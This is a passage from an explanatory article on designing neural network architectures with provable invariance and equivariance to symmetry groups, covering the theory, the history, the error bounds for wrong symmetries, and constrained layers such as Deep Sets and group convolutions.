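# Building guaranteed invariances into neural network architectures

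## What it means to build an invariance into a network

A neural network is invariant to a change in its input if the change does not affect its output. Engineers can train the network on many changed copies of its examples, in the hope that it learns to ignore the change, or they can design the network so that its output cannot depend on the change, whatever weights it learns. With the second method, they can prove mathematically that the invariance holds for every input. With the first, they rely on tests, and even very good results do not rule out failure on a new input.

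A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the coordinates of each atom in a molecule, and passes them through a series of layers to produce other numbers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to each sum. People choose the architecture, which is the formula with the weights left unspecified, and training then sets the weights automatically. During training, a program measures how far the network's answers on a set of examples are from the correct ones, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

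### Groups, orbits and two kinds of symmetry

Sliding a photograph a few pixels sideways should not change the label a classifier gives it. Turning a molecule in space does not change its energy, and reordering the answers to a multiple-choice question does not change which one is right. Each of these changes belongs to a transformation group, a set in which every change can be undone by a change in the set (five pixels left, five pixels right) and any two changes made in succession amount to a single change in the set. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) gives the formal definition, which also requires a change that does nothing and requires that combining changes be associative. Blurring a photograph falls outside the definition because no operation restores the lost detail.

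Groups vary enormously in size. The quarter-turns of a square image form a group of four. Four answer options have 24 possible orders, and fifty items have about 3 × 10⁶⁴. Jegelka and Tahmasebi (2025) point out in *Recent developments in geometric machine learning* that this is far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A molecule has infinitely many rotations.

Write g·x for the result of applying the change g to the input x. The orbit of x is the set of all the versions g·x that the group can produce. An image has at most four versions under quarter-turns, so its orbit holds at most four images, and fewer if the picture is itself symmetric. Every input belongs to exactly one orbit. A function f is invariant if

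f(g·x) = f(x) for every g in the group and every input x,

which amounts to giving one answer per orbit.

Many tasks call for a different property. If a network's job is to mark which pixels of a photograph belong to the cat, then moving the cat should move the marks. The word for this is equivariance:

f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every g in the group and every input x.

An interatomic potential, a model that predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them, needs both invariance and equivariance. When the molecule rotates, the predicted energy must stay the same and the force vectors must rotate with the molecule. Likewise, if a model scores answer options, reordering the options should reorder the scores in the same way (equivariance) and leave the chosen answer unchanged (invariance).

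Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, treat invariance as the special case of equivariance in which transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. They also argue that a network should not be invariant from the first layer on. If an early layer discarded the position of every feature, later layers could not detect whether the features were in the right arrangement, such as whether an eye, a nose and a mouth were arranged as a face. Networks are therefore usually built with equivariant layers and a last step that makes the output invariant.

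### Proof against observation

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ on the input x. A built-in invariance is a statement about the architecture:

for every θ, every g and every x: f(g·x; θ) = f(x; θ).

A learned invariance is a statement about one trained network, with the particular weights θ* that its training happened to reach:

for the g and x that someone tried: f(g·x; θ*) ≈ f(x; θ*).

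The first statement holds exactly, apart from rounding, for all weights and all inputs. The second holds only approximately, for one set of weights and a finite list of inputs. Because the built-in version holds for every θ, it holds before training, at each training step and after any retraining that keeps the architecture. In *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, Nordenfors and Flinth (2025) name exact equivariance throughout training as a benefit of equivariance by design. No amount of testing can turn the second statement into the first, and for a list of fifty items even a single input's orbit is too large to check.

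A model with two weights is enough to show the difference. Suppose two identical thermometers hang in the same room, and a model has to estimate the temperature from their readings a and b:

f(a, b) = w₁·a + w₂·b.

Suppose a network takes readings a and b from two thermometers and outputs f(a, b) = w₁·a + w₂·b. The order of the readings depends only on how the thermometers were wired, so it should not affect the output. Swapping the readings gives w₁·b + w₂·a, and the difference between the two outputs is (w₁ − w₂)·(a − b). This is zero for all readings only if w₁ = w₂. An engineer can therefore build in the invariance by using a single weight and writing f(a, b) = w·(a + b). The order of the readings then cannot affect the output, whatever value w takes after training.

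Now suppose that the engineer keeps both weights and trains on samples with their readings in random order. Because the recorded temperatures contain some noise and the random swaps do not balance perfectly, training might end with w₁ = 0.503 and w₂ = 0.497. For readings of 20 and 22 degrees, the model returns 20.994 in one order and 21.006 in the other, a gap of 0.012 degrees that would pass any reasonable test. But if one sensor fails and sends 1000 while the other sends 0, the model returns 503 for (1000, 0) and 497 for (0, 1000), a gap of 6. The gap grows in proportion to |a − b|, so some pair of readings exceeds any fixed tolerance.

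Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* that linear models like this one can avoid the remaining gap. If the measure of error is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, as the squared error is) and training averages over all the transformed versions of each example, then the weights with the lowest error are exactly invariant. Training to the end on every pair in both orders would therefore give w₁ = w₂. The weights here are 0.503 and 0.497 because training used random swaps of a finite sample. Lyle and colleagues add that the result does not carry over to non-linear models with non-convex errors, which describes nearly every network that people use. In their experiment, a network that trained on rotated handwritten digits became less sensitive to the rotation of digits but more sensitive to the rotation of clothing pictures.

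### A short history

The idea is almost as old as neural networks. *Towards Geometric Deep Learning*, a history of the field in The Gradient, credits Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert with bringing group theory into machine learning in their book *Perceptrons*. Their group invariance theorem showed that if a network's output does not change under a group of transformations, one can express that output in terms of the group's orbits. They used the theorem to prove limits on what the simple networks of the day could learn.

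Those early networks had no tolerance for shifts, so users had to move each pattern to a standard position to get reliable results. Kunihiko Fukushima, at the Japan Broadcasting Corporation, removed this need with the neocognitron, a character-recognition network that applied the same learnable weights at every position in the image and then pooled the results over neighbouring positions. Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories simplified the design into what is now called the convolutional network and trained it to read the digits on envelopes for the US Postal Service. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole image. If the image shifts, the layer's output shifts by the same amount, except near the edges.

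A convolutional layer has no such property for rotations. Cohen and Welling showed that filtering a rotated image does not in general give the rotated result of filtering the original, and they fixed this by replacing shifts with a more general group of transformations. Their group convolution applies a filter at every position and in every orientation that the group contains, such as the four quarter-turns. If the group contains only shifts, the result is an ordinary convolutional network. Their network reached an error of 2.28% on a standard set of rotated handwritten digits, the best result at the time.

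By 2021 researchers had designed networks for images, sets, graphs, molecules and curved surfaces, mostly in separate literatures. Bronstein and colleagues compared this to nineteenth-century geometry, when several rival geometries existed with no clear relation between them. In 1872 the mathematician Felix Klein organized those geometries by classifying each according to the transformations that leave its properties unchanged. Bronstein and colleagues proposed organizing architectures in the same way, under the name "geometric deep learning", by first stating the symmetries of the data and then deriving the network from them.

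Through most of this history, researchers built symmetries into networks to make learning more efficient, and the guarantee was a by-product. A network with a symmetry built in does not need training examples to learn it, and Cohen and Welling presented their method as a way to learn from less data.

### Why the guarantee interests people concerned with safety

For safety, the guarantee that comes as a by-product may be the more valuable part, because guarantees about neural networks are scarce. A test checks one input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, a 2026 paper on verifying larger networks, defines formal verification as proving that a property holds for every input in a specified region. The most common property is local robustness, which requires the classifier to give the same label to every image within a certain small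 distance of a given one.

Proofs of this kind are hard to get because the problem is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Verifiers have nonetheless improved quickly, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes. In their report on the field's annual competition, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call verification an open problem "despite significant efforts over the last years". The largest network among their benchmarks has 138 million weights, while a well-known one for aircraft collision avoidance has about 13,000. Large language models have many billions. Tools that check a network as actual software, including rounding, can handle only much smaller networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at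 the Software Level* (2025) puts their upper limit at 64 to 512 neurons.

Size is only one of the difficulties. Each task in the competition consists of one trained network, one property and a time limit. A proof about one set of weights does not transfer to another, so the proof has to be redone if the network is retrained. Invariance is also awkward for these tools to check, because it compares two runs of the same network, one on x and one on g·x. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's standard language for properties could not express those that involve several runs of one network until a new version came out in 2026.

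A built-in invariance avoids the search. The proof concerns only the architecture, so it can be done before training, and it usually takes a few lines of algebra. It does not get harder as the number of weights grows, because it does not depend on their values. For the thermometers, the whole proof is that a + b = b + a. This seems an advantage over verifying a network after training, but it is available only for properties that someone can state exactly and build into the structure. Most of what people want from AI systems does not yet meet that condition.

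### Consistent is not the same as correct

An invariance guarantee ensures that a model gives the same answer for every input in an orbit, but not that the answer is correct. For example, the model f(a, b) = w·(a + b) ignores the order of its readings for any w. With w = 0.5 it returns their average, but with w = −17 it reports −714 degrees for a room at 21. The model's accuracy depends on its weights, and so on the training and the data.

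An invariant model of any size can still be wrong. A language model whose structure rules out any effect of option order can choose the same wrong answer in all 24 orders of four options. Because an invariant model gives the same answer to every version of an input, it gets all of them right or all of them wrong. This makes accuracy easier to measure, since testing one version of each input is enough. But it also removes a warning sign. When a model whose architecture does not enforce the symmetry changes its answer after a reordering, the user learns that the answer was shaky.

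The guarantee covers only the group of transformations that the designer chose. A network that is invariant to shifts may still fail on rotations. Changing a single pixel in a photograph generally puts it in a different orbit, and invariance does not limit how much the network's outputs for two orbits may differ, however similar the images look.

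## Choosing the transformations and checking that they are harmless

A proof of invariance shows only that a network ignores a transformation. Whether it should depends on the task, so engineers have to decide this before designing the network. Training cannot correct a wrong choice, because the invariance holds for every setting of the weights.

The claim to check has three parts: the group, how it acts on the inputs, and how the outputs should respond. For an interatomic potential, the group might be all rotations R in three dimensions, which move each atom from r to R·r, leave the energy alone and turn each force F into R·F. If f* is the true function, which assigns the correct answer to every input, the claim is

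f*(g·x) = g·f*(x) for every g in the group and every input x that can occur.

Choosing the group's action takes as much care as choosing the group. If the input includes an electric field around the molecule, a rotation has to turn the field as well as the molecule, or the claim of invariance is false. For some properties people want from AI systems, such as honesty, nobody has identified a usable group.

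### What a wrong symmetry costs

Suppose that sixes and nines each make up 10% of a set of printed digits, and that rotating the sixes by 180 degrees produces exactly the nines. A classifier that is invariant to this rotation must give each 6 the same label as the 9 it turns into, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. It therefore misclassifies at least half of the sixes and nines, which is 10% of all digits. A larger network or more data would not lower this minimum.

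Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, compared this calculation with a real network that was invariant to quarter-turns and mirror flips. On printed digits, the invariant network reached 92.5% accuracy, against 96.6% for an ordinary convolutional network. Its accuracy was slightly above the calculated maximum of 90%, probably because a rotated 9 is not quite a 6 in some fonts. The invariant network got only 63% of the sixes and 76% of the nines right, but more than 93% of every other digit.

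On handwritten digits, much of the loss in accuracy was on digits other than sixes and nines, so an engineer who considered only those two would have missed it. Accuracy on twos fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, because a flipped handwritten 2 can look like a 5. Fours and sevens had a similar problem under a quarter-turn followed by a flip.

The general bound follows from the same reasoning. An invariant classifier gives one label to a whole orbit, so the best it can do is to choose the label that is most common there. For a finite group, its error rate is at least

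Σ over orbits O of [ P(O) − max over y of P(O, y) ],

where P(O) is the probability that an input falls in the orbit O, and P(O, y) is the probability that it falls there and has the correct label y. If an orbit contains one input with label A and probability 0.3, and another with label B and probability 0.4, the best choice is B and the orbit adds 0.3 to the error. Wang and colleagues prove the bound for infinite groups as well, with an integral in place of the sum. A sufficiently flexible invariant classifier can reach it, so no tighter bound is possible.

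When the output is a number, an invariant model's mean squared error is at least the variance of the correct answers within each orbit, averaged over the orbits. Suppose the first of the two thermometers from the earlier example is accurate and the second is faulty. The correct answers for the readings (20, 22) and (22, 20) are then 20 and 22. If the two pairs are equally likely, a model that ignores the order of the readings does best by answering 21 for both pairs, with a mean squared error of 1.

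Computing these bounds requires knowing how often each version of an input occurs and what its correct answer is. Wang and colleagues call this the major limitation of their theory. A rough estimate can still be enough to reject a group.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

A symmetry can be right for some inputs and wrong for others, so Wang and colleagues classify each pair of an input x and a transformation g:

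- The symmetry is correct at that pair if g·x can also occur and f*(g·x) = g·f*(x).
- It is incorrect if g·x can occur but f*(g·x) ≠ g·f*(x).
- It is extrinsic if g·x never occurs.

Invariance to half-turns is correct for the digit 0, which still looks like a 0, incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for a 4, because people do not write upside-down fours.

Only incorrect pairs add to the error bound, but extrinsic pairs can also affect accuracy. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers found that extrinsic symmetry can help, and the 2023 paper shows that it can also do harm. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace had different shades of grey, drawn from ten narrow bands that alternated between left and right. Mirrored workspaces never occurred, so the mirror-symmetric controller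 faced no unavoidable error. But to distinguish left from right, it had to learn which shades belonged to which side. It succeeded in 71.5% of trials, against 99.5% for an ordinary convolutional network, which could use position directly.

### When the symmetry is true but the data are lopsided

A chair lying on its side is still a chair, so rotation should not change its label. In a collection of chair models, however, nearly all stand upright. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) calls this distributional symmetry breaking, meaning that the true function is symmetric but x and g·x are not equally likely. An object's orientation can then help to identify it, but a symmetric model cannot use that information.

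They would also describe sixes and nines this way, as distinct digits that happen to look alike when rotated. The handwritten digits partly support this view. The symmetric network of Wang and colleagues still recognized 93.7% of handwritten sixes and 95.3% of nines, which would not have been possible if a half-turn changed a typical 6 into a typical 9.

Their test for lopsided data needs no knowledge of how anyone collected them:

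1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Apply a random transformation from the group to each example in one half.
3. Train a small classifier to tell the transformed examples from the untouched ones.
4. Measure its accuracy on examples that it did not train on.

If all orientations are equally common, the classifier performs at chance, with about 50% accuracy. If every object appears in one recognizable orientation, the accuracy approaches 100% for an infinite group such as 3D rotations. For the four quarter-turns, the maximum is 87.5%, because one in four random turns is by zero degrees and leaves the image unchanged.

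The table gives their results for four datasets, along with the performance of models tested on the data in its original orientations. The last column is for models with a built-in symmetry.

| Dataset | Original-or-transformed test | Ordinary training | Training on rotated copies | Built-in symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 86.9% | 98.8% correct | 97.6% correct | 98.0% correct |
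| ModelNet40 (3D shapes) | 93.9% | 78.1% correct | 62.0% correct | 60.1% correct |
| QM7b (small molecules), dipole vector | 89.7% | error 0.100 atomic units | error 0.052 | error 0.041 |
| QM9 (small molecules), dipole size | 98.3% | error 0.275 debye | error 0.245 | error 0.131 |

All four datasets were strongly aligned. This was expected for ModelNet40, since most researchers use a pre-aligned version. The alignment of QM9 probably comes from the default settings of the software that generated the molecules' shapes. Lawrence and colleagues also tested crystals written out as text for training a language model. The order of the atoms in the text should not matter, but a classifier could tell original from shuffled lists with 95% accuracy.

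Alignment alone does not predict whether symmetry will hurt. Symmetry lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on ModelNet40 but helped on the molecules, even though QM9 had the highest score on the alignment test. To explain the difference, Lawrence and colleagues tried to predict the correct answer from an object's orientation alone. On ModelNet40 they reached 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, so the orientation did carry information about the label. On the original molecular data, the improvement over random rotation was 5% or less. When they turned the QM7b molecules so that every dipole pointed along the same axis, orientation became very informative, and an ordinary model beat the symmetric one.

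Lawrence and colleagues also have a hypothesis about why symmetry helped with the molecules. Whole molecules in QM9 have a preferred orientation, but small groups of neighbouring atoms have a much weaker one. The test's accuracy fell from 98.3% on whole molecules to 65.9% on these fragments. A network that treats a fragment the same way in every orientation could benefit from this. They say that the causal link is hard to establish.

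The symmetry may still be worth keeping despite the losses on ModelNet40. The accuracy of the model with ordinary training fell from 78.1% to 16.9% when the test shapes were randomly oriented, and from 98.8% to 40.7% on randomly rotated digits. Orientation is useful only while the inputs follow the same convention as the training data. If a robot has to recognize a chair that has fallen over, I expect the symmetric model's 60% to be more useful than the other model's 78%.

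### Choosing a smaller group

If some transformations in the group change the correct answer, the simplest fix is to leave them out. Many molecules are chiral, meaning they exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and no rotation turns one into the other. The right group for these molecules depends on the task, as Du, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *A New Perspective on Building Efficient and Expressive 3D Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*. A molecule and its mirror image have the same energy, so a model of energy can be invariant to reflections as well as rotations. But one form may be a medicine and the other a poison, so a model of drug effects should be invariant to rotations only.

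Reflections are easy to include by accident. They preserve every distance between atoms and every angle between bonds, so a network that receives only distances and angles gives the same output for a molecule and its mirror image. *E(3)-equivariant models cannot learn chirality* (2024) notes that molecule generators of this kind produce the two forms at random.

To separate the forms, a model needs a quantity that rotations preserve and reflections change. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Molecular Chirality via Chiral Determinant Kernels*, use the determinant of three vectors,

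det(a, b, c) = (a × b)·c,

which is the volume of the box that the vectors span, with a sign. Rotating all three vectors multiplies the determinant by 1, and reflecting them multiplies it by −1. For example, the unit vectors along the x, y and z axes have determinant 1, and flipping the z direction gives −1. In the common case of a central atom with four different neighbours, two of the vectors run from the centre to two neighbours, and the third joins the other two neighbours. If the neighbours are in a standard order, the sign tells which form the molecule has.

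*Chi-Geometry* (Weaver and Lupo Pasini, 2025) tested the theory on artificial molecules with random elements and positions. Two reflection-invariant networks did no better than chance at telling left-handed from right-handed centres. An earlier study had reported 65.7% accuracy for one of these architectures, DimeNet++, although in theory it can reach only about 50%. Weaver and Lupo Pasini attribute the excess to accidental correlations in the earlier benchmark. The other network was an implementation of the SE(3)-Transformer, an architecture that Shi and colleagues list as sensitive to reflections, so an architecture's name is weak evidence of which symmetry group a particular implementation respects.

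Dropping reflections from the group makes it possible to learn the difference but does not guarantee that a network will learn it. In the same experiment, a plain network with no reflection symmetry also did no better than chance.

When no theory settles the choice, engineers can train one model per candidate group and compare them. Goel, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* for the task of predicting the three-dimensional positions of 16 body joints from a flat picture. In their basic set-up, the model with no symmetry had the lowest error, 34.7. The error was 39.5 when the model could exchange the left and right sides of the body as a whole, and 47.5 when it could exchange each left joint with its right counterpart independently. In a second task, forecasting traffic at 207 sensors in Los Angeles, treating sensors as interchangeable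 only within two clusters of highways beat treating all of them as interchangeable.

### Supplying the quantity that breaks the symmetry

A model of falling objects cannot be symmetric under all rotations, because gravity pulls in one direction. In *Learning Physical Dynamics with Subequivariant Graph Neural Networks*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2022) keep only the rotations and reflections that leave the direction of gravity unchanged. One way to build such a model is to start with a fully symmetric network and give it the direction of gravity as an extra input.

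Goel and colleagues give a short proof that this works for any group. Let h(x, v) be a network that is equivariant when both of its inputs transform, so that h(g·x, g·v) = g·h(x, v). Now fix v as the downward direction and define f(x) = h(x, v). If g leaves v unchanged, then

f(g·x) = h(g·x, v) = h(g·x, g·v) = g·h(x, v) = g·f(x).

The second equality uses g·v = v, which fails for a rotation that tips the vertical. The symmetry guarantee therefore covers only rotations about the vertical axis, together with any reflections in the original group that keep the vertical fixed. Alternatively, the system can measure the direction of gravity each time and pass it in with the objects. The full symmetry then holds for the pair, so if the objects and the gravity vector rotate together, the prediction rotates with them.

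*Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (Borgi, Severino and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit on simulated charged particles in a gravitational field. Fully symmetric models predicted the particles' future positions with a mean squared error of about 0.10 to 0.13. With the direction of gravity as an input, the error fell to about 0.02. The error was just as low when the model learned the direction from the data, and the learned direction lay along the true vertical axis in every reported case. However, learning the direction complicates the guarantee, because the axis of the remaining symmetry isn't known until training ends.

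### Approximately symmetric architectures

Sometimes a symmetry is roughly true and nobody can name what breaks it. A designer can then add an unconstrained part to each symmetric layer:

f(x) = β·W_sym·x + α·W_free·x.

The matrix W_sym satisfies the symmetry constraint, and W_free is unconstrained. With α = 0 the layer is exactly symmetric, and a larger α allows larger departures from exact symmetry.

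The difficulty is choosing α for every layer. In *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026) let the network adjust α during training. They prove, under assumptions about how training converges, that the final α is at most a constant times the distance between the data and a symmetrized version of them, so α goes to zero if the data are fully symmetric. On ModelNet40, their method raised the accuracy of a small symmetric network from 68% to 80% for randomly rotated shapes, and from 68% to 90% for aligned ones. For another network, which predicts the movements of a running person, it cut the error from 33.9 to 22.6.

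The distance in this theorem measures asymmetry in the data, and a preferred orientation counts as asymmetry even if the true function is perfectly symmetric. On aligned shapes, some layers did lose the symmetry. The model's 90% is for aligned shapes, and the theorem guarantees nothing about its performance on tilted ones.

In *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026) tested a shape classifier that receives orientation information alongside the shape. It scored 88.0% on aligned shapes but 14.8% after an extra rotation that this information did not record. The strictly symmetric version scored about 84% in both cases.

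Their own method relaxes the symmetry only during training. They add a signal p to the input that marks a fixed direction or position, with a strength λ that falls to zero by the end. If each of the network's L layers can stretch differences between its inputs by a factor of at most M, the departure from exact symmetry is at most

2·λ·M^L·‖p‖.

When λ = 0, the bound is zero and the finished model regains its original guarantee. If the model keeps even a small nonzero λ, the bound may be too loose to be useful, because the factor M^L is already 1,024 with M = 2 and ten layers.

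Temporary relaxation made the shape classifier slightly better, at 84.6% on both aligned and rotated shapes. A weaker symmetric network improved from 67.5% to 79.6%, which suggests that strict symmetry had made it hard to train. The method also worked in forecasts of smoke plumes, where the symmetry was only approximate. The strict network had an error of 81.2 and the temporarily relaxed one 79.8, close to the 79.4 of a network that stayed approximate. These results give a designer who needs the guarantee good reason to try temporary relaxation before permanent relaxation.

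### A checklist

- Write down the group, its action on every part of the input, and the required response of every output.
- Apply the transformations to real examples from every class, and ask people who know the task to label the results without seeing the originals. Include combinations, such as a turn followed by a flip.
- If any labels change, estimate the minimum error from the orbit bound before training anything. Ignoring a difference that matters can also give an attacker an opening.
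- Train a classifier to tell original from transformed data. If it succeeds, check whether orientation predicts the answer, and whether inputs in use will keep the same orientation.
- After removing transformations or adding an input such as gravity, state the guarantee for the group that remains.
- Test the actual code on a transformation that it should respect and on one that it should not, such as a mirror image.
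- If the finished model is only approximately symmetric, report a bound on the departure, or do not call it a guarantee.

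## Constraining the layers

The most direct way to build a chosen symmetry group into a network is to restrict every layer to equivariant functions. Training then adjusts only the parameters that the restriction leaves free. To find the restriction, the engineer has to specify how each transformation in the group acts on a layer's inputs and outputs.

### The condition on one layer

In most applications, a transformation g acts on a list of numbers by multiplying it by a matrix, ρ(g). For example, multiplying a list of three readings by a suitable matrix of zeros and ones reorders them. The matrices must combine as the transformations do, so that ρ(g)·ρ(h) = ρ(gh). A family of matrices with this property is called a representation of the group. A layer's input and output can have different representations, ρ_in and ρ_out.

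Suppose that a linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Transforming the input first gives W·ρ_in(g)·x, and transforming the output afterwards gives ρ_out(g)·W·x. The layer is equivariant if the two results agree for every x. Matrices that agree on every x are equal, so the condition is

W·ρ_in(g) = ρ_out(g)·W for every g in the group.

Most layers also add a constant vector b, the bias. Setting x to zero in the same comparison shows that ρ_out(g)·b = b, so no transformation may change the bias.

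If two matrices satisfy the condition, so does any weighted sum of them. An engineer can therefore solve the equations once, before training, for a set of basis matrices B₁, …, B_k, and write W = c₁·B₁ + … + c_k·B_k. The network learns the coefficients c. Every choice of c gives an equivariant layer, so the guarantee holds for all weights.

A short calculation extends the guarantee to a stack of layers. Let the first layer, f₁, take representation ρ₀ to ρ₁, and let the second, f₂, take ρ₁ to ρ₂. Then

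f₂(f₁(ρ₀(g)·x)) = f₂(ρ₁(g)·f₁(x)) = ρ₂(g)·f₂(f₁(x)).

The same step works for any number of layers, linear or not. If the last layer's output representation is the identity matrix for every g, transforming the input leaves the final output unchanged, so the whole network is invariant. The argument works only if every layer satisfies the condition and uses the previous layer's output representation as its input representation. A reviewer who has the representation at each layer can check the layers one at a time, including their biases.

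### Reordering a set

For a set of n items with one number each, ρ_in(g) and ρ_out(g) are both the permutation matrix P that carries out the reordering. The condition becomes W·P = P·W. Write W_ij for the weight that connects input item j to output item i. If a reordering τ moves item i to position τ(i) and item j to position τ(j), the condition requires that

W_τ(i)τ(j) = W_ij.

Some reordering takes any item to any other, so all the diagonal weights W_ii must be equal. Some reordering also takes any pair of different items to any other such pair, so all the off-diagonal weights must be equal. No reordering turns a pair of different items into a single item, so the diagonal and off-diagonal values can differ. The full solution is

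W = λ·I + β·11ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones. A layer on 100 items has 10,000 free weights without the condition and 2 with it. *Deep Sets* (2017) proved that a layer of this kind is equivariant to reordering if and only if its weights have this pattern, and the layer is now named after the paper.

The layer multiplies each item by λ and adds β times the total. With λ = 2 and β = 1, the items (1, 2, 6) have a total of 9 and become (11, 13, 21). In the order (2, 1, 6), they become (13, 11, 21), the same outputs reordered. Adding up the outputs then gives an invariant number. The thermometer model w·(a + b) is the simplest case, with a single invariant layer.

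Items usually have several features each. *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) gives the general form, in which output i is

L₁(x_i) + L₂(Σ_{j≠i} x_j),

and L₁ and L₂ are ordinary linear maps with no constraint. With 64 features per item, the layer has 2 × 64² = 8,192 weights, whether the set contains three items or three thousand.

Smaller groups constrain the weights less. If the only allowed reorderings are cyclic shifts, every entry moves by the same number of places and wraps around at the end. Jegelka and Tahmasebi show that W_ij can then depend only on the offset from j to i, so a layer with 100 positions has 100 free weights. This layer is an ordinary convolution. In a network on graphs, the input is a table of connections between nodes. Reordering the nodes permutes the table's rows and columns together, and the allowed weight matrices are linear combinations of 15 basis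 matrices.

### Group convolution, step by step

For shifts and quarter-turns of an image, the group convolution of Cohen and Welling works as follows:

1. Take a small filter, such as a 3 × 3 grid of weights, and make four copies of it, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.
2. Slide each copy over the image. The result is a stack of four maps, one per orientation. If the filter responds to an edge that is dark on the left and bright on the right, an image with such an edge gives a strong response in the first map. Turning the image by 90 degrees moves that response to the second map, at the turned position.
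3. In the next layer the input is a stack of four maps, so each filter has four planes of weights. To turn this filter by 90 degrees, turn every plane and also move each plane one place along the cycle of orientations. The four turned copies again produce four maps.
4. Add a bias and apply a nonlinear function to each number. All four maps in a stack must have the same bias, or a rotation would change which bias a response receives.
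5. After the last convolution, take the maximum over the four orientations at each position. This gives a single map that turns with the image. Pooling over all positions as well makes the output invariant.

Step 3 is a single formula. Let h run over all combinations of position and orientation, let f be the stack of maps and ψ the filter:

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h f(h)·ψ(g⁻¹h).

Transforming the input by u replaces f(h) with f(u⁻¹h). Substituting h = u·k, which only changes the order of the terms in the sum, gives

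Σ_h f(u⁻¹h)·ψ(g⁻¹h) = Σ_k f(k)·ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹k) = [f ⋆ ψ](u⁻¹g).

Transforming the input by u transforms the output's positions and orientations by u, as equivariance requires. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) cites a theorem that a linear operation is equivariant if and only if it is a group convolution, so using only group convolutions excludes no equivariant linear layer.

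Cohen and Welling also tested their advice against making a network invariant too early. On rotated handwritten digits, a network that took the maximum over orientations after every layer had an error of 3.21%, compared with 2.28% for one that did so only at the end and 5.03% for an ordinary convolutional network. Early pooling also satisfies the condition, so it gave the same guarantee as late pooling but with lower accuracy.

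The method requires four times as much computation per weight, or eight times if the group includes mirror flips. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018), which applies the method to microscope images of tissue, therefore describes its maps as coming in groups of 4 or 8. Computation grows with the size of the group, so the method cannot cover all rotations exactly. In the plane, a designer can choose a finer set of angles, although a square pixel grid maps exactly onto itself only under quarter-turns. In three dimensions, the options for a finer set are limited. Apart from groups built around a single main axis, *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) lists only the rotation groups of the Platonic solids, the largest of which has 60 rotations.

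### Continuous rotations through invariant quantities

A molecule can turn by any angle about any axis. According to Lippmann and Hamprecht, the oldest way to make a network exactly invariant to these rotations is to give it only distances and angles computed from the atoms' coordinates. These quantities do not change when the molecule turns, so the output cannot change either, and the rest of the network needs no constraint for rotations.

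A network that outputs an invariant energy can still predict forces. The force on an atom is the negative gradient of the energy with respect to that atom's position. If the energy is the same for every orientation of the molecule, its gradient rotates with the molecule, so the forces are automatically equivariant.

In principle, this approach loses nothing. Jegelka and Tahmasebi cite a classical theorem that any function of vectors v₁, …, v_n that is invariant to rotations and reflections depends only on their inner products v_i·v_j. A function whose output is a vector that turns with the input has the form

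f(v₁, …, v_n) = Σ_t h_t(all inner products)·v_t.

The functions h_t can be ordinary neural networks. But 100 vectors have 5,050 inner products, counting each vector with itself, and the network's output also must not depend on the order of the atoms. Many designs therefore keep less information. They label each atom with its chemical element, then repeatedly compute a new label for each atom from an unordered list of its neighbours' labels and distances.

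Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2022), in *Incompleteness of graph neural networks for points clouds in three dimensions*, proved that this can fail. The procedure works well on triangles, where a network given only distances learned to predict the angles. But they also constructed pairs of different structures that no network of this kind can distinguish, even if every atom counts as a neighbour of every other. Their basic example repeats along one axis, with six atoms per repeat in three pairs, C and C′, W and W′, and V and V′. The distance from C to W in one structure equals the distance from C to W′ in the other, and vice versa. Since W and W′ have the same label, the swap does not change any atom's unordered list.

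The construction also yields finite structures, some of them chemically plausible. However the network is trained, it predicts the same energy for both structures in a pair. Because practical models are smooth, it also predicts similar energies for structures close to either one, so the errors are not limited to exact pairs. This is as bad for accuracy as choosing a wrong symmetry, since the network has an unintended invariance that the true energy need not share.

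Adding angles separates these pairs, though Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti warn that some networks that use angles may fail to distinguish other pairs. GemNet-OC, one of the designs compared in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025), also uses dihedral angles, which describe the twist along a chain of four atoms. Each of its messages depends on four atoms at once.

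### Features that rotate in known ways

A network that holds only invariant numbers cannot pass a direction from one atom to another. Hidden layers can instead hold vectors and more complicated quantities, if the architecture specifies how each one rotates. Such features are called steerable because a known matrix turns the feature for one orientation into the feature for any other.

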